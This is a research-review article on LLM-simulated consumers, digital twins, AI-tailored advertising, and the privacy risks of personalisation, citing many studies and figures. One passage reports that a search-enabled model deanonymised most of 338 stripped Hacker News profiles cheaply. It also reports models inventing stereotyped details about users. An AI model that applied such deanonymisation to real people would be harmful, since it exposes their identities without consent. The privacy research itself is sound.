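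Personality is much harder to infer than gender. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three language models transcripts of interviews in which 555 American adults talked about recent events in their lives. The models rated each speaker on a short personality questionnaire that the speakers had also completed. The highest correlation between the models' ratings and the speakers' own was 0.27, so the model's ratings accounted for about 7% of the variation in people's answers. Another model gave nearly the same ratings each time the researchers repeated the test, so a company could easily mistake its consistency for accuracy.

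More training data may help somewhat. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a specialised model, developed on over three million job interview transcripts, that reached an average correlation of 0.37, which explains about 14% of the variation. That is still a weak basis for classifying a customer as a "Logical Strategist" who would prefer a detergent advert that presents evidence.

### Wrong guesses

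The errors tend to follow stereotypes. In Zaman and Garimella's study, Llama labelled 46% of the women as men but only 8% of the men as women. It placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. Its explanations often cited programming or finance as a sign that the writer was a man, and modern software as a sign of youth. They also cited fluent English as evidence that the writer was American. When Llama guessed a country outside the four in the study, it named the United States or the United Kingdom 91% of the time.

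These mistakes won't average out over a campaign. The system would record a woman who asks about Linux as a man every time it updated her profile, and an older customer who uses design software would keep getting copy written for people half her age.

Models also link race to spending power. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, for the social class of a Black person, 12% of its answers were "lower-class", compared with 4% for a white person and none for the other groups.

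Models add details even when they are given little information, as GPT-4o did when it gave Alice a family. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 language models three facts about an invented user and asked for personalised writing. Another model then checked every statement about the user. It accepted those that repeated a fact or followed from one by a single step of common sense, and rejected those that relied on a stereotype or had no basis. It rejected between 35% and 49% of the statements, depending on which model wrote them.

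An unsupported statement can still be true, and some of the tasks encouraged the models to invent details. The failure rate was 59% when the models had to describe the user's apartment, but 27% when they had to choose a birthday gift. Choosing a gift is closer to advertising, so the lower figure is probably more relevant. Asking a model to check itself isn't a reliable remedy. Qwen3-8B, the worst of the 12 models, rated 13% of its own statements as unsupported, while the outside check found 49%.

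### What simulation protects

Sakhinana and colleagues write that synthetic experiments "ensure inherent privacy compliance". This is nearly true for Alice, because writing and testing her advertisement requires no real customer's data.

However, simulation reduces the need for personal data less than it seems to. An ordinary A/B test assigns people to versions at random, so it can work without knowing their interests or income. But to choose which of the 128 versions in the earlier example to show each viewer, a company needs the equivalent of seven yes-or-no facts about that person, because 2⁷ = 128. If simulation makes it cheap to write 128 versions, it gives the company a reason to collect more data about real customers.

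Many personas also come from real people. Columbia's digital twins use individual survey answers, and *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* describes agents that researchers built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) reports that other developers use online profiles and chatbot logs. A persona copied from one customer's record still contains that customer's data, even under an invented name, whereas one that averages 5,000 customers discloses little about any of them.

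Removing names has never been enough to protect privacy. Latanya Sweeney found that ZIP code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of Americans. An average ZIP code has roughly 10,000 residents, while 80 years of birth dates and two genders make about 58,000 combinations, so most residents have a unique combination.

Language models can do something similar with ordinary text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed links, names and other direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model with web search identified 226 of them and misidentified 25, at $1 to $4 per profile. These users were easier to find than most because they had never hidden who they were.

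A harder test used partly redacted interviews in which scientists discussed their work with an AI interviewer. The model identified nine of the 33 scientists who had described past research, as far as the researchers could verify. A shopper who says she likes travel reveals far less about who she is than a scientist who describes a published project. But a detailed customer interview could mention an employer, an illness and a home town, and such details make a digital twin seem lifelike.

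Companies may not need that much detail. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that in marketing tasks, personas with only an age and a gender predicted behaviour correctly 61.8% of the time, compared with about 51% to 53% for detailed customer profiles. If that holds more widely, building personas from full customer records adds a privacy risk and makes predictions worse.

### Ways to use less data

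Grouping people limits what an advertisement can reveal. If a service with 100 million users sorts them into 256 clusters, as in the Douyin example, the average cluster has about 390,000 members. Knowing someone's cluster doesn't identify them, but combining it with other data might. If the members were spread evenly across 1,000 towns, knowing both cluster and town would narrow the group to about 390 people. Cluster membership can itself be sensitive when most members share an illness or a debt problem. The platform also still needs each user's click history to assign them to a cluster.

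Matching on the device avoids handing over the user's history. A phone could download advertisements for all 256 clusters, compare them with a profile that never leaves the phone, and show the best match. The company would learn nothing from the choice, but a click on the version for cluster 17 would probably reveal that the user belongs to cluster 17. Advertisers want to count clicks and sales, so a private design also has to report totals without linking them to individuals.

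A related design keeps the profile on the device while a large model on a server does most of the writing. In *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026), the server drafts an answer to a user's question and a small model on the device adapts it. To test the design's privacy, the researchers had a model play an attacker on the server and guess one trait for each of 200 cases. It was right 58.5% of the time, compared with 100% when the server received the whole profile and 55% when the attacker had only the question. The gap between 58.5% and 55% is seven cases, which could be chance.

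That 55% is a reason for caution about contextual advertising, which uses the current page or search instead of a profile. The case for it is strong, because a detergent maker can put a practical advertisement beside an article on stain removal without knowing who is reading. But what people search for and read also reveals their traits. Someone who searches for glucose test strips has disclosed a likely illness to the search engine, and if they click an advertisement that leads to a page for people with diabetes, the seller can infer it too. An ordinary advertising auction may also send the reader's details to every bidder, unless the site removes them first.

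## Do simulated consumers respond as real people do?

The simulated consumers of Sakhinana and colleagues gave Tide clickability scores of 66%, 83% and 92.5%. Real people click on display advertisements, the banners and boxes around a page's content, far less often. In *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a Google Ads campaign for a jelly product. Its advertisements appeared 974,423 times and got 3,578 clicks, a rate of 0.37%, which is about 1/250 of Tide's top score.

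Such scores could still rank drafts correctly. Forecasting and ranking are different abilities, so they need separate tests.

### Why a rating is not a click-through rate

A model that rates an advertisement is given the whole text, so its rating mostly measures interest and misses two other steps that lead to a click. Real people must also notice the advertisement and be willing to leave what they are doing. If 5% of visitors notice a banner, 20% of those are interested, and 30% of the interested ones click, the click-through rate is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

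Sakhinana and colleagues got similar scores with models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and concluded that the degree of personalisation matters more than the choice of model. But these models were trained on much of the same text, which probably includes a lot of marketing advice in favour of personalisation, so their scores could be similar and still not match how real shoppers respond.

### A test on a real campaign

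The jelly campaign ran separately for five segments, so Choi and colleagues knew how often each one clicked during a week in April 2026. They gave GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, the advertisement's text and picture, along with a persona with the segment's age range, gender, parental status, income range and interest in shopping. They then asked the model whether this user would click.

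The researchers repeated the question many times and converted the answers into a forecast:

predicted clicks = I × (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N

Here I is the number of times the advertisement appeared to the segment, N is the number of simulated decisions, and each y is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. If 50 of 10,000 decisions are clicks, the predicted click rate is 0.5%, so 20,000 appearances should produce 100 clicks. For each version of the instructions, the researchers simulated 974,423 decisions, one for every real appearance.

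Given only the demographic persona and the advertisement, the model predicted 947,516 clicks, which is a click rate of 97% and 265 times the real number. Choi and colleagues think the model treated the question as whether the persona would like the product.

They then told the model that most users ignore advertisements, and tried adding other information. They measured the result by the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between predicted and real clicks across the 35 combinations of segment and day. The average combination had 102 real clicks, so predicting zero every time would have given an error of 102.

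| Method | Mean absolute error (clicks) |
|---|---|
| Model told that most users ignore advertisements | 153.5 |
| Model given a detailed persona and a typical click-through rate of 0.5% | 109.9 |
| Zero clicks for everyone | 102 |
| A rate of 0.2% for everyone, without a model | 51.1 |
| Model given a detailed persona and a hint about age | 37.7 |
| Model given a basic persona and a hint about age | 24.9 |

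The best version had half the error of the best simple guess, which was 0.2%. This comparison favours the simple guess, because an advertiser with a new product wouldn't know to pick 0.2%. Guessing 1% would have given an error of 176.2.

Most of the improvement, however, came from telling the model in one sentence that younger adults tend to show much stronger "banner blindness" (the habit of ignoring advertisements) than older adults. In this campaign, the two oldest segments did click the most.

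| Segment | Real rate | Predicted with a typical rate | Predicted with the age hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers, 45–54 | 0.68% | 0.13% | 0.50% |
| Fathers, 55–64 | 0.61% | 0.06% | 0.70% |
| Mothers, 35–44 | 0.27% | 0.19% | 0.22% |
| Men without children, 25–34 | 0.20% | 0.31% | 0.17% |
| Women without children, 25–34 | 0.17% | 0.45% | 0.26% |

Without the hint, the model predicted that clicks would fall with age, which was nearly the reverse of what happened. With the hint, it correctly ranked both segments over 45 above all three younger ones. The hint is less clear about how the two older segments compare with each other and how the three younger ones compare among themselves. The model got only one of these four comparisons right. Some of the real differences were small, so this is weak evidence against the model, but the model seems to have added little beyond the hint.

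The hint had some support from an earlier study of recommendations for research papers, which found a similar age pattern. A simple rule based on that study, without any model, had an error of 54.5. But young people might click more on an advertisement for a video game, and the same hint would then make the forecast worse. Choi and colleagues compared all their versions on the same week of the same campaign. They didn't fix the instructions in advance and test them on a new campaign, and they acknowledge that the results don't show how well the method would work elsewhere.

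Adding personality and occupation to the persona, along with the date and time, raised the error from 24.9 to 37.7. Choi and colleagues suggest that such details lead the model to produce reasons why the person would want the product. A persona described as a sociable teacher, for instance, might "need" jelly for the staff room. Google doesn't offer personality or occupation as targeting options, so the researchers had no measured values for the people who saw the advertisement, and the added details may have been noise. The effect is also less certain than the two figures suggest, because adding personality without occupation raised the error only to 26.1, within the variation between repeated runs.

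The wording of the hint mattered about as much. Replacing "tend to show much stronger" with "exhibit significantly more" raised the error for the basic persona from 24.9 to 35.2. Across three kinds of persona, the better wording lowered the error by 8% to 30%. Because clicks are so rare, a tiny change in the model's tendency to answer yes has a large effect on the forecast. If the real rate is 0.37%, an increase of 0.1 percentage points raises the forecast by 27%. An advertiser without results to compare couldn't tell which wording to trust.

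### Picking the better of two versions

Choi and colleagues compared audiences, while an advertiser with several drafts needs to compare advertisements. Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, tested simulated consumers on this kind of comparison at Amazon, using 40 past A/B tests of visual designs, half of which had measured clicks and half subscriptions. A language model wrote 935 personas from anonymised records of shoppers' behaviour, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rated the designs in the role of each persona.

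When the model saw both designs together and scored each from 1 to 10, the average scores picked the real winner in 75% of the click tests and 80% of the subscription tests. When it scored each design on its own, those figures fell to 40% and 45%, slightly worse than tossing a coin. The model's scores therefore seem to be of little use unless it can compare the designs. Alice's clickability score of 85% was for a design scored on its own.

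The 75% is 15 correct answers out of 20, and random guessing would do at least that well about 2% of the time. Benomar and colleagues chose the side-by-side method because it did best among four formats on these same tests, so part of its lead over the other three may be luck. They also left out tests with an unclear winner, which are the hardest to predict. Across all 40 tests, Claude Opus, a larger model, got only 60% right with the same method.

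A model can also have a high success rate without being useful. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) points out that published collections of A/B tests mostly contain wins for the changed version, because companies build changes they expect to succeed and like to publicise the ones that did. A model that always picked the new page would score 75% to 85% on such a collection. This probably doesn't explain the whole Amazon result, since the same model without a persona picked the winner in only 45% of the click tests.

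More detailed personas did better in the Amazon tests, where personas reduced to demographics were right in 65% of the click tests and 30% of the subscription tests. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' test on marketing emails, by contrast, personas with only an age and a gender correctly predicted high or low click rates 70% of the time, compared with 58.6% for detailed customer profiles. The source of the detail may explain the difference. Amazon's personas were based on what shoppers had done, while GPT-5.2 had written the email profiles from web information about a brand's typical customers. Even so, the size of the gap is uncertain because 30% of 20 tests is only six.

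*SimGym* (2026) adds some support with data from 50 online shops. Simulated shoppers correctly predicted 77% of the time whether a change to a shop would raise or lower the share of visitors who put something in their basket. The predicted changes in that share had a correlation of 0.55 with the real ones. When the researchers removed the description of the type of buyer and kept only the shopping task, the success rate fell to 44%.

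A model can predict the direction of an effect correctly but misjudge its size. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) used headlines from the website Upworthy, where phrasing a headline as a question lowered the click-through rate by about 0.12 percentage points. GPT-4o mini's predictions implied a drop of 0.045 points. Adjusting the predictions with real results brought the best estimate to 0.079 points, but a company needs to have such results first.

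All these systems represent a shopper only through a persona. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) calls the assumption that the persona is enough "persona completeness". One of its example personas is a 35-year-old frequent shopper who loves electronics and is loyal to brands. If half of the people who fit that description bought headphones last week, the persona doesn't show whether a particular shopper did, which is the fact that matters most to someone selling headphones.

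### Surveys about buying

The most favourable evidence comes from surveys, which only ask people what they would buy. Researchers from the consultancy PyMC Labs and the manufacturer Colgate-Palmolive used 57 surveys about proposed personal care products (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*). In these surveys, 9,300 Americans had each seen one product and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy it. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then answered as simulated consumers with the same ages, incomes and other known traits.

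The models nearly always chose 3 when asked for a rating from 1 to 5, whereas most people chose 4 or 5. Maier and colleagues therefore had the models answer in words, and used embeddings to measure how similar each answer was to five reference statements, one for each rating. They turned the similarities into probabilities by subtracting the lowest from each and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. For example, an answer might have similarities of 0.50, 0.52, 0.56, 0.64 and 0.58 with the statements for 1 to 5. After the subtraction, these become 0, 0.02, 0.06, 0.14 and 0.08, which add up to 0.30. The probability of a 4 is therefore 0.14 divided by 0.30, or 47%, and the average rating is 3.9.

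The researchers then correlated the simulated consumers' average ratings with the human averages across the 57 products. Human averages vary by chance, so a second group of people wouldn't reproduce them exactly. To estimate a realistic ceiling, the researchers repeatedly split the human participants in half and correlated the two halves' averages. GPT-4o's correlation was about 90% of that ceiling. For example, if the two halves had a correlation of 0.70, the simulated consumers' correlation with the human averages would be about 0.63.

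This result depended on demographic details. Without them, Gemini reached only 50% of the ceiling, down from 92%, because it rated nearly everything highly. Yet the overall spread of its ratings, with plenty of 4s and 5s, was closer to the human one. A company that checked only that spread would have picked the version that was worse at telling products apart.

Maier and colleagues adjusted their reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method might work less well on others. The models also didn't consistently reproduce differences by gender, region or ethnicity. People discuss toothpaste and similar products at length online, which gives a model plenty to learn from, but there are no such discussions of a new kind of product. The surveys also measured intentions rather than purchases. Participants gave an average of 4 out of 5 to products that nobody could yet buy, and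 they could say they would buy one without spending any money.

### Digital twins

A digital twin has a harder task, because it has to answer as one particular person. Early results looked good in a first test of the Columbia dataset, described in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), where twins answered questions that the researchers had held back. The twins were 72% accurate, which was 88% of the accuracy that the real people achieved when they answered the same questions again.

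Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people from the same dataset. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job. They also gave GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers and had it complete the same studies as if it were that person.

For each outcome, the researchers correlated the twins' answers with those of their human counterparts. The average correlation was 0.20, so the twins accounted for about 4% of the differences between people. The correlation was 0.145 for twins given only demographic data and 0.08 for a model given no information about the person.

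The accuracy figures were much higher, but they are easy to misread because even random answers scored 62.9%. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is off by one of six possible steps, and counts as 83% accurate. By this measure the twins scored 74.8%, and twins given only demographics scored 74.6%. Adding hundreds of a person's own answers barely brought the twin's answers closer to that person's, although it made it somewhat easier to predict who would score higher than whom.

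That ability to sort people could still be useful to an advertiser, and people are hard to predict by any method. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 people's answers to the question it had to predict, and its predictions never reached a correlation of 0.29 with people's actual answers. The twins matched that model when it was trained on about 180 people, although they had seen no answers to the question. But they estimated a group's average answer only about as accurately as a sample of ten people would.

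More recent models may not solve the problem by themselves. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither beat GPT-4.1.

The twins differed from real people in consistent ways. Their answers showed more knowledge and more careful reasoning, much as Yu Ma expected. For example, they failed to reproduce the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse option to a menu makes a similar, better option more popular. They did reproduce a well-known experiment showing that people tend to stay with a default choice, but not a newly designed one, probably because the model's training data described the old experiment. A marketer who checks a simulation against textbook effects may therefore be testing whether the model has memorised them.

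The twins' answers understated how intrusive their human counterparts found online targeting. A company that asked simulated consumers whether an advertisement went too far would therefore probably get too reassuring an answer.

### Stereotypes and missing differences

Simulated people also differ too little from one another, a problem known as flattening. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers varied less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes. Some real shoppers hate coupons and others drive across town for one, but their twins tend to be moderately in favour of coupons.

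Adding traits to personas doesn't reliably restore the differences between people. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured how far apart personas were in a Qwen model's internal representations. The average distance fell from 14.4 to 5.9 when they added education, decision style and background to personas that had only an age and a gender. They also checked whether groups of people who disagreed strongly about the look of websites still disagreed when GPT-4o imitated them. Across pairs of groups, the correlation between real and simulated disagreement was −0.37, so the pairs that disagreed most in reality tended to disagree less than other pairs in the simulation. The researchers had picked only pairs with strong disagreement, which makes a high correlation harder to get but doesn't explain a negative one.

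When simulated people differ from one another, the differences often follow group stereotypes. Peng and colleagues compared responses on a scale from 0 to 1. A twin given a person's full set of survey answers responded 0.13 away from a twin given only that person's demographics, and 0.25 away from the person. Even if a 60-year-old man said in his survey that he loves skincare, his twin could still respond like a typical 60-year-old man.

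An advertiser who tunes copy on such simulated consumers will tend to produce clichés that score well with them. Alice's invented family shows how this could happen. When GPT-4o reviewed its own advertisement, it praised the family picnic as a good match for her interest in fashion and travel. The same model had written the advertisement, so its review didn't catch the assumption that she had a family. Repeating the process would favour drafts with more family scenes, and the score would rise whether or not women like Alice have children.

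If flattening makes simulated students and pensioners react almost alike, the advertiser may conclude that one version suits both and never find out that real pensioners dislike it. Peng and colleagues also found that twins were less accurate for people with lower incomes and less education. Tests of copy for a budget detergent would therefore be least reliable for the people most likely to need it.

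Simulating more consumers does not correct a model's systematic errors. In the Amazon tests, 100 personas predicted about as well as 935. If a model rates a family picture half a point too high, using a thousand simulated consumers makes the average more precise but does not remove the half-point error.

### What advertisers can use them for

The evidence supports using simulated consumers to narrow a set of drafts. A company with 20 headlines could have a model compare them in pairs, drop the weakest and test the rest on real customers. Benomar and colleagues recommend roughly this, and point out that a simulation could take hours where an A/B test takes weeks. Even at 75% to 80% accuracy, though, the model would get one in four or five comparisons wrong. The error rate will be higher when the drafts are nearly equal, as 20 headlines all written by one model may well be.

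Simulated consumers may also help to find confusing copy. None of these studies tested this directly, but Maier and colleagues found that the models' comments were more detailed than people's and included specific concerns. Using these comments to find unclear copy carries little risk because a writer can check each one against the text. For example, if a comment points out that "eco-friendly" could refer to either the detergent or the bottle, the writer can see that the copy is unclear, even if no real shopper would have asked about it.

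A company can also combine tests on simulated consumers with tests on real people. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) describes methods that use a model's predictions to reduce the number of people an experiment needs, while keeping its statistical guarantees. The experiment still includes some real people, whose answers show how far the model's predictions can be trusted.

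The evidence doesn't support using simulated consumers to predict how a particular customer will react, to decide that a group won't mind an advertisement, or to forecast clicks and sales. In the jelly campaign, an advertiser who valued each click at 50 cents and relied on the model's first answers would have expected about $474,000 worth of clicks but received only $1,789 worth.

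## Does tailoring make advertisements more persuasive?

Suppose a detergent maker replaces its slogan with versions that a model has written for different customer segments, and its click-through rate goes up. The model may write better than the company's copywriter, in which case one good slogan for everybody would have worked as well. The tailoring has helped only if each segment responds better to its own version than to an equally well-written general one. Even if people say in a survey that they like the new versions, sales may not change.

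Most research on persuasive language models has not examined tailoring. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) included only one study that explicitly personalised the messages.

### Models against copywriters

In surveys, people now tend to like AI advertisements at least as much as human ones. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, showed each of 800 Americans a pair of advertisements for an invented phone and asked which they preferred. People had made one advertisement. For the other, language models such as GPT-5 wrote the text, an image generator made the picture, and a researcher picked the best version. Each pair used one of four well-known persuasion techniques and was judged by 200 people.

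| Technique | What the advertisement appeals to | Preferred the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Endorsement by experts | 63.0% |
| Consensus | Popularity with other users | 62.5% |
| Cognition | Reasoning and product features | 59.5% |
| Scarcity | Limited time or supply | 51.5% |

Participants chose the AI versions 59.1% of the time overall, although the AI's small lead for scarcity could easily be chance. All 200 people in a group judged the same pair, so the study compares only four AI advertisements with four human ones, and a better copywriter might have reversed the result.

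Participants who mistook the AI advertisement for human work preferred it 71.5% of the time, compared with 50.3% for those who identified it correctly. Meguellati and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI. But they asked who had made the advertisement after participants had chosen, so liking it may have led some participants to assume that a human made it.

Results from live campaigns are more mixed. BestMediaInfo's *AI-generated ads deliver human-level CTR in live campaigns* reports on a study of more than 300,000 display advertisements, which found about equal click-through rates for AI and human versions from the same advertiser, campaign and day. Researchers at NYU Stern found that advertisements made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks per appearance than those made by human experts, though this was the best result rather than the average.

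Models can also learn from clicks to write better copy. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, which Meta trained on past advertisements that differed only in their text. For ten weeks in 2024, Meta gave each of 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an earlier model. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%.

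AdLlama rewrites the advertiser's text without any information about who will see it, so the model achieved this gain without tailoring. Better writing may not explain the whole gain, because advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements, which gave Meta's software more to choose from.

AI-written copy can also do worse than the copy it replaces. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, studied a large international online retailer that used a model to rewrite the titles of its Google advertisements. The retailer randomly assigned 1.2 million products to new or original titles. The new titles got fewer views and clicks. Sales were 4.5% lower, though that difference could be due to chance. Fang and colleagues suspect that the model, which had no special training for this task, left out words that shoppers search for.

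### Matching copy to a personality

In 2024 Matz and colleagues reported four studies in which messages that ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than untailored ones. This was an early sign that a model could do at almost no cost the psychological targeting that Cambridge Analytica had promised.

Meguellati and colleagues tested tailoring to two personality traits: openness, which includes curiosity about new things, and neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel overwhelmed. They took human-written lines from an earlier study and had GPT-3.5, already an old model, write a one-line phone advertisement for each trait. Each of 400 Americans rated one of the four lines, picked a favourite from all four, and then completed a personality questionnaire.

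The AI-written lines received 51.1% of the choices and the human-written lines 48.9%. These figures compare the writers but don't measure the effect of tailoring, because they count everyone's choices regardless of personality. The two lines written for open people together received 58% of the choices, so a company might have done well to show one of them to everybody.

The ratings come closer to a test of tailoring. People who scored high on openness rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5 after seeing the AI's openness line, compared with 3.69 for other people. They also liked the advertisement more and were more interested in learning about the phone. The neuroticism line didn't have this effect. The people it was meant for rated their intention to buy at 3.77, compared with 4.15 for others, though this difference could be due to chance. Meguellati and colleagues suggest that anxious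 people avoid advertisements that touch on their worries unless the advertisements also offer safety.

However, even the openness result may not be due to the wording. It compares different people who saw the same line, and curious people may be more interested in any new phone. A better test would give some curious people the openness line and others an equally good general line, then compare their reactions.

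The study also used questionnaire scores, which an advertiser would rarely have. Suppose the right version of an advertisement raises sales by 10% and the wrong one lowers them by 10%. If a company classifies 60% of its customers correctly, its average gain is 0.6 × 10% − 0.4 × 10%, or 2%. Models infer personality poorly from conversations, so misclassification could remove most of the benefit.

### A live test on Meta

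El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, tested tailoring by age and gender, which Meta's advertising reports cover. They had three language models write 780 advertisements for 20 articles from The Guardian. Sixty were for a general audience. The other 720 were for women, men, adults aged 18 to 24 or adults aged 55 and over, and used one of three methods:

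- Adapting the language, for example by using an informal, energetic tone for young adults.
- Adding themes that the article doesn't contain, such as nostalgia for older adults.
- Emphasising different parts of the article, such as the physical challenge of a hike for men and the scenery for women.

GPT-4o rated the results, and the researchers chose the best advertisements for one travel article. They ran these in the UK for three days, with a separate test for each group. The table shows the share of people reached who liked, shared, saved, commented on or otherwise interacted with the advertisement.

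| Audience | Picture without text | General text | Adapted language | Added themes | Changed emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26% | 21% | 27% | 26% | 25% |
| Men | 21% | 22% | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| Aged 18–24 | 24% | 20% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Aged 55 and over | 13% | 19% | 14% | 20% | 19% |

None of the three methods produced a significant overall gain. Among women, adapted language did better than the general text, but the picture without any text did almost as well as adapted language. El Fraihi and colleagues found that adapted language significantly reduced engagement among older adults.

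The results are evidence against a large effect, but the test was too small to rule out a small gain that would still matter to a large advertiser. Each version reached roughly 500 to 800 people, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of four percentage points between two equally good versions. At an engagement rate of 22%, a relative gain like the 1.789% on Douyin would be 0.4 percentage points, and a test would need about 180,000 people per version to detect it reliably.

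They also don't isolate the effect of the wording. Meta's testing tool divides the audience into separate groups, but within each group its software still shows the advertisement to the people it predicts will respond. If it shows one version to keen travellers and another to less interested people, the first will get more engagement even if the wording makes no difference. Results from advertisements for one travel article may also not apply to products such as detergent, and people can like or comment on an advertisement without buying anything.

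El Fraihi and colleagues then surveyed 800 people, 200 from each group, about the same advertisements. Men, women and young adults most often said they would engage with the general version, with 36% to 40% of each group choosing it. On Meta, the general version had no such lead. Older adults most often said the version with adapted language would appeal to people like them, although that version had reduced their engagement. An advertiser who relied on a survey could therefore have picked the wrong version for any of these groups.

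### Wording that changes the audience

In another experiment, El Fraihi and colleagues let Meta show the advertisements to UK adults of any age or gender. The picture without text reached an audience that was 62.7% male. Adding text in language adapted for women reduced the male share to 54.4%. Changing the text's emphasis for young adults raised their share of the audience from 40.9% to 49.1%. In both cases, text that a model had written for a group moved the audience about eight percentage points towards that group, even though the advertiser hadn't targeted anyone.

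For older adults, the text had the opposite effect. They made up 14.1% of the audience for the picture alone, but only about 8% when the text used language or themes meant for them. Meta's software apparently predicted that older people wouldn't be interested in this article, and the tailored text made it show them the advertisement even less.

This makes tailoring harder to separate from targeting. An advertiser who changes only the words may also change who sees them, and a higher click-through rate could come from the new audience. The tailored versions in the live test were also often cheaper. Among young adults, each engagement cost €0.10 with adapted language and €0.13 with the general text. So an advertiser could have a good reason to tailor its copy even if nobody finds the tailored version more persuasive.

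### Field experiments on clicks and purchases

The field experiment most favourable to tailoring took place on WhatsApp. *Frontiers: Generative AI and Personalized Video Advertisements* (Kapoor and Kumar, 2025) describes the experiment, which was run with an Indian company that sells environmentally friendly household products. The company's customers were randomly assigned to three groups. The first received a personalised video in which a digital copy of the brand's ambassador talked about something suited to their purchase history. The second received a personalised picture with text, and the third all received the same general video.

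The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's research brief *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a personalised video had a click-through rate 9.4 percentage points above that of a personalised picture and 6.5 points above that of a general video. The general video therefore beat the personalised picture by about 2.9 points, so a more engaging format could matter more than tailoring.

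The 6.5-point gain is large, and a difference in audience is unlikely to explain it because Kapoor and Kumar assigned the customers at random. But it doesn't show that a model can find the right words for each person, because the company's marketing staff controlled the scripts and the AI turned them into videos. A customer who had bought dishwashing liquid heard her name and a suggestion to try the company's cleaning sheets, so the product could change along with the wording, as in the shampoo example. The 21,328 participants were also already on the company's customer list. They saw only one such message, and videos that greet people by name may lose their appeal once every shop sends them.

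The cost estimates help explain why companies are interested anyway. Recording a celebrity and building the digital copy costs about $120,000, after which 10,000 personalised videos cost less than $10,000. That comes to about $13 per video. For 100,000 videos, the estimated total is $220,000, or $2.20 each.

Fang and colleagues measured purchases as well as clicks. The online retailer sends notifications to customers' phones, and its staff used to write a few dozen messages a month, so many people got the same one. One day in December 2023, the retailer randomly divided 13.7 million customers into two groups. About 2,000 different messages went out across the first group, mostly standard ones that staff had written. In the second group, about 40% of customers received messages from a pool of nearly 2.7 million written by AI, and the rest still received messages from staff.

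The share of customers who bought something was 3.0% higher in the group with AI messages. Average spending was 1.6% higher, which could be due to chance. Customers in that group also returned 11.4% fewer of their orders, so the experiment gives no sign that the messages led people to buy things they regretted. But it switched from human to AI writing at the same time as it went from a few messages to millions, so it can't show how much of the gain came from tailoring the message to the customer.

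### What a small gain is worth

Without AI messages, about 1,600 in every million of the retailer's customers (0.16%) bought something that day. The AI messages added 48 buyers per million, with a margin of error from about 5 to 91. The average order was $15.52, so 48 more orders would bring in about $745.

That is little money for a million messages, but this retailer has hundreds of millions of customers. If it messaged 300 million of them every day and the effect lasted, it would gain 14,400 buyers a day and over $80 million in sales a year. The true figure could be much lower, because the measured gain in sales was smaller than this and uncertain.

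A customer's chance of buying on a given day rose from 0.1600% to 0.1648%. At that rate, someone who received a message every day would make one additional purchase in 57 years. If the whole effect came from the 40% who received AI messages, each of them would make one additional purchase in 23 years.

However, individual customers can differ greatly from the average. If the whole effect came from one customer in a hundred, each of those customers would make one extra purchase about every seven months. Fang and colleagues found that newer, less active and lower-spending customers tended to respond more strongly to the retailer's AI tools in general. People also see advertisements from many companies, so small effects could add up, unless the companies mostly take sales from one another.

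### When tailoring goes too far

More tailoring isn't always better. Pengfei Xie, Hongjie Sun and Yan Sun ran three experiments with AI-generated advertisements for travel, sports drinks and smart speakers. According to the Advertising Research Foundation's *The Inverted U-Shaped Effect of Personalization on Consumer Attitudes* (2025), people liked moderately personalised advertisements more than those with a little or a lot of personalisation, a pattern that looks like an upside-down U on a graph.

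The researchers explain the shape as a balance between usefulness and threat. An advertisement for beach holidays is useful to someone who likes beaches. Mentioning her recent divorce and bank balance makes it hardly more useful, but reveals how much the company knows about her. The effect was stronger among people who worry more about privacy. *How Much Personalization Is Too Much in AI Ads?*, a Journal of Advertising Research podcast episode with Xie, advises marketers to aim for a moderate level of personalisation and be open about how they use data.

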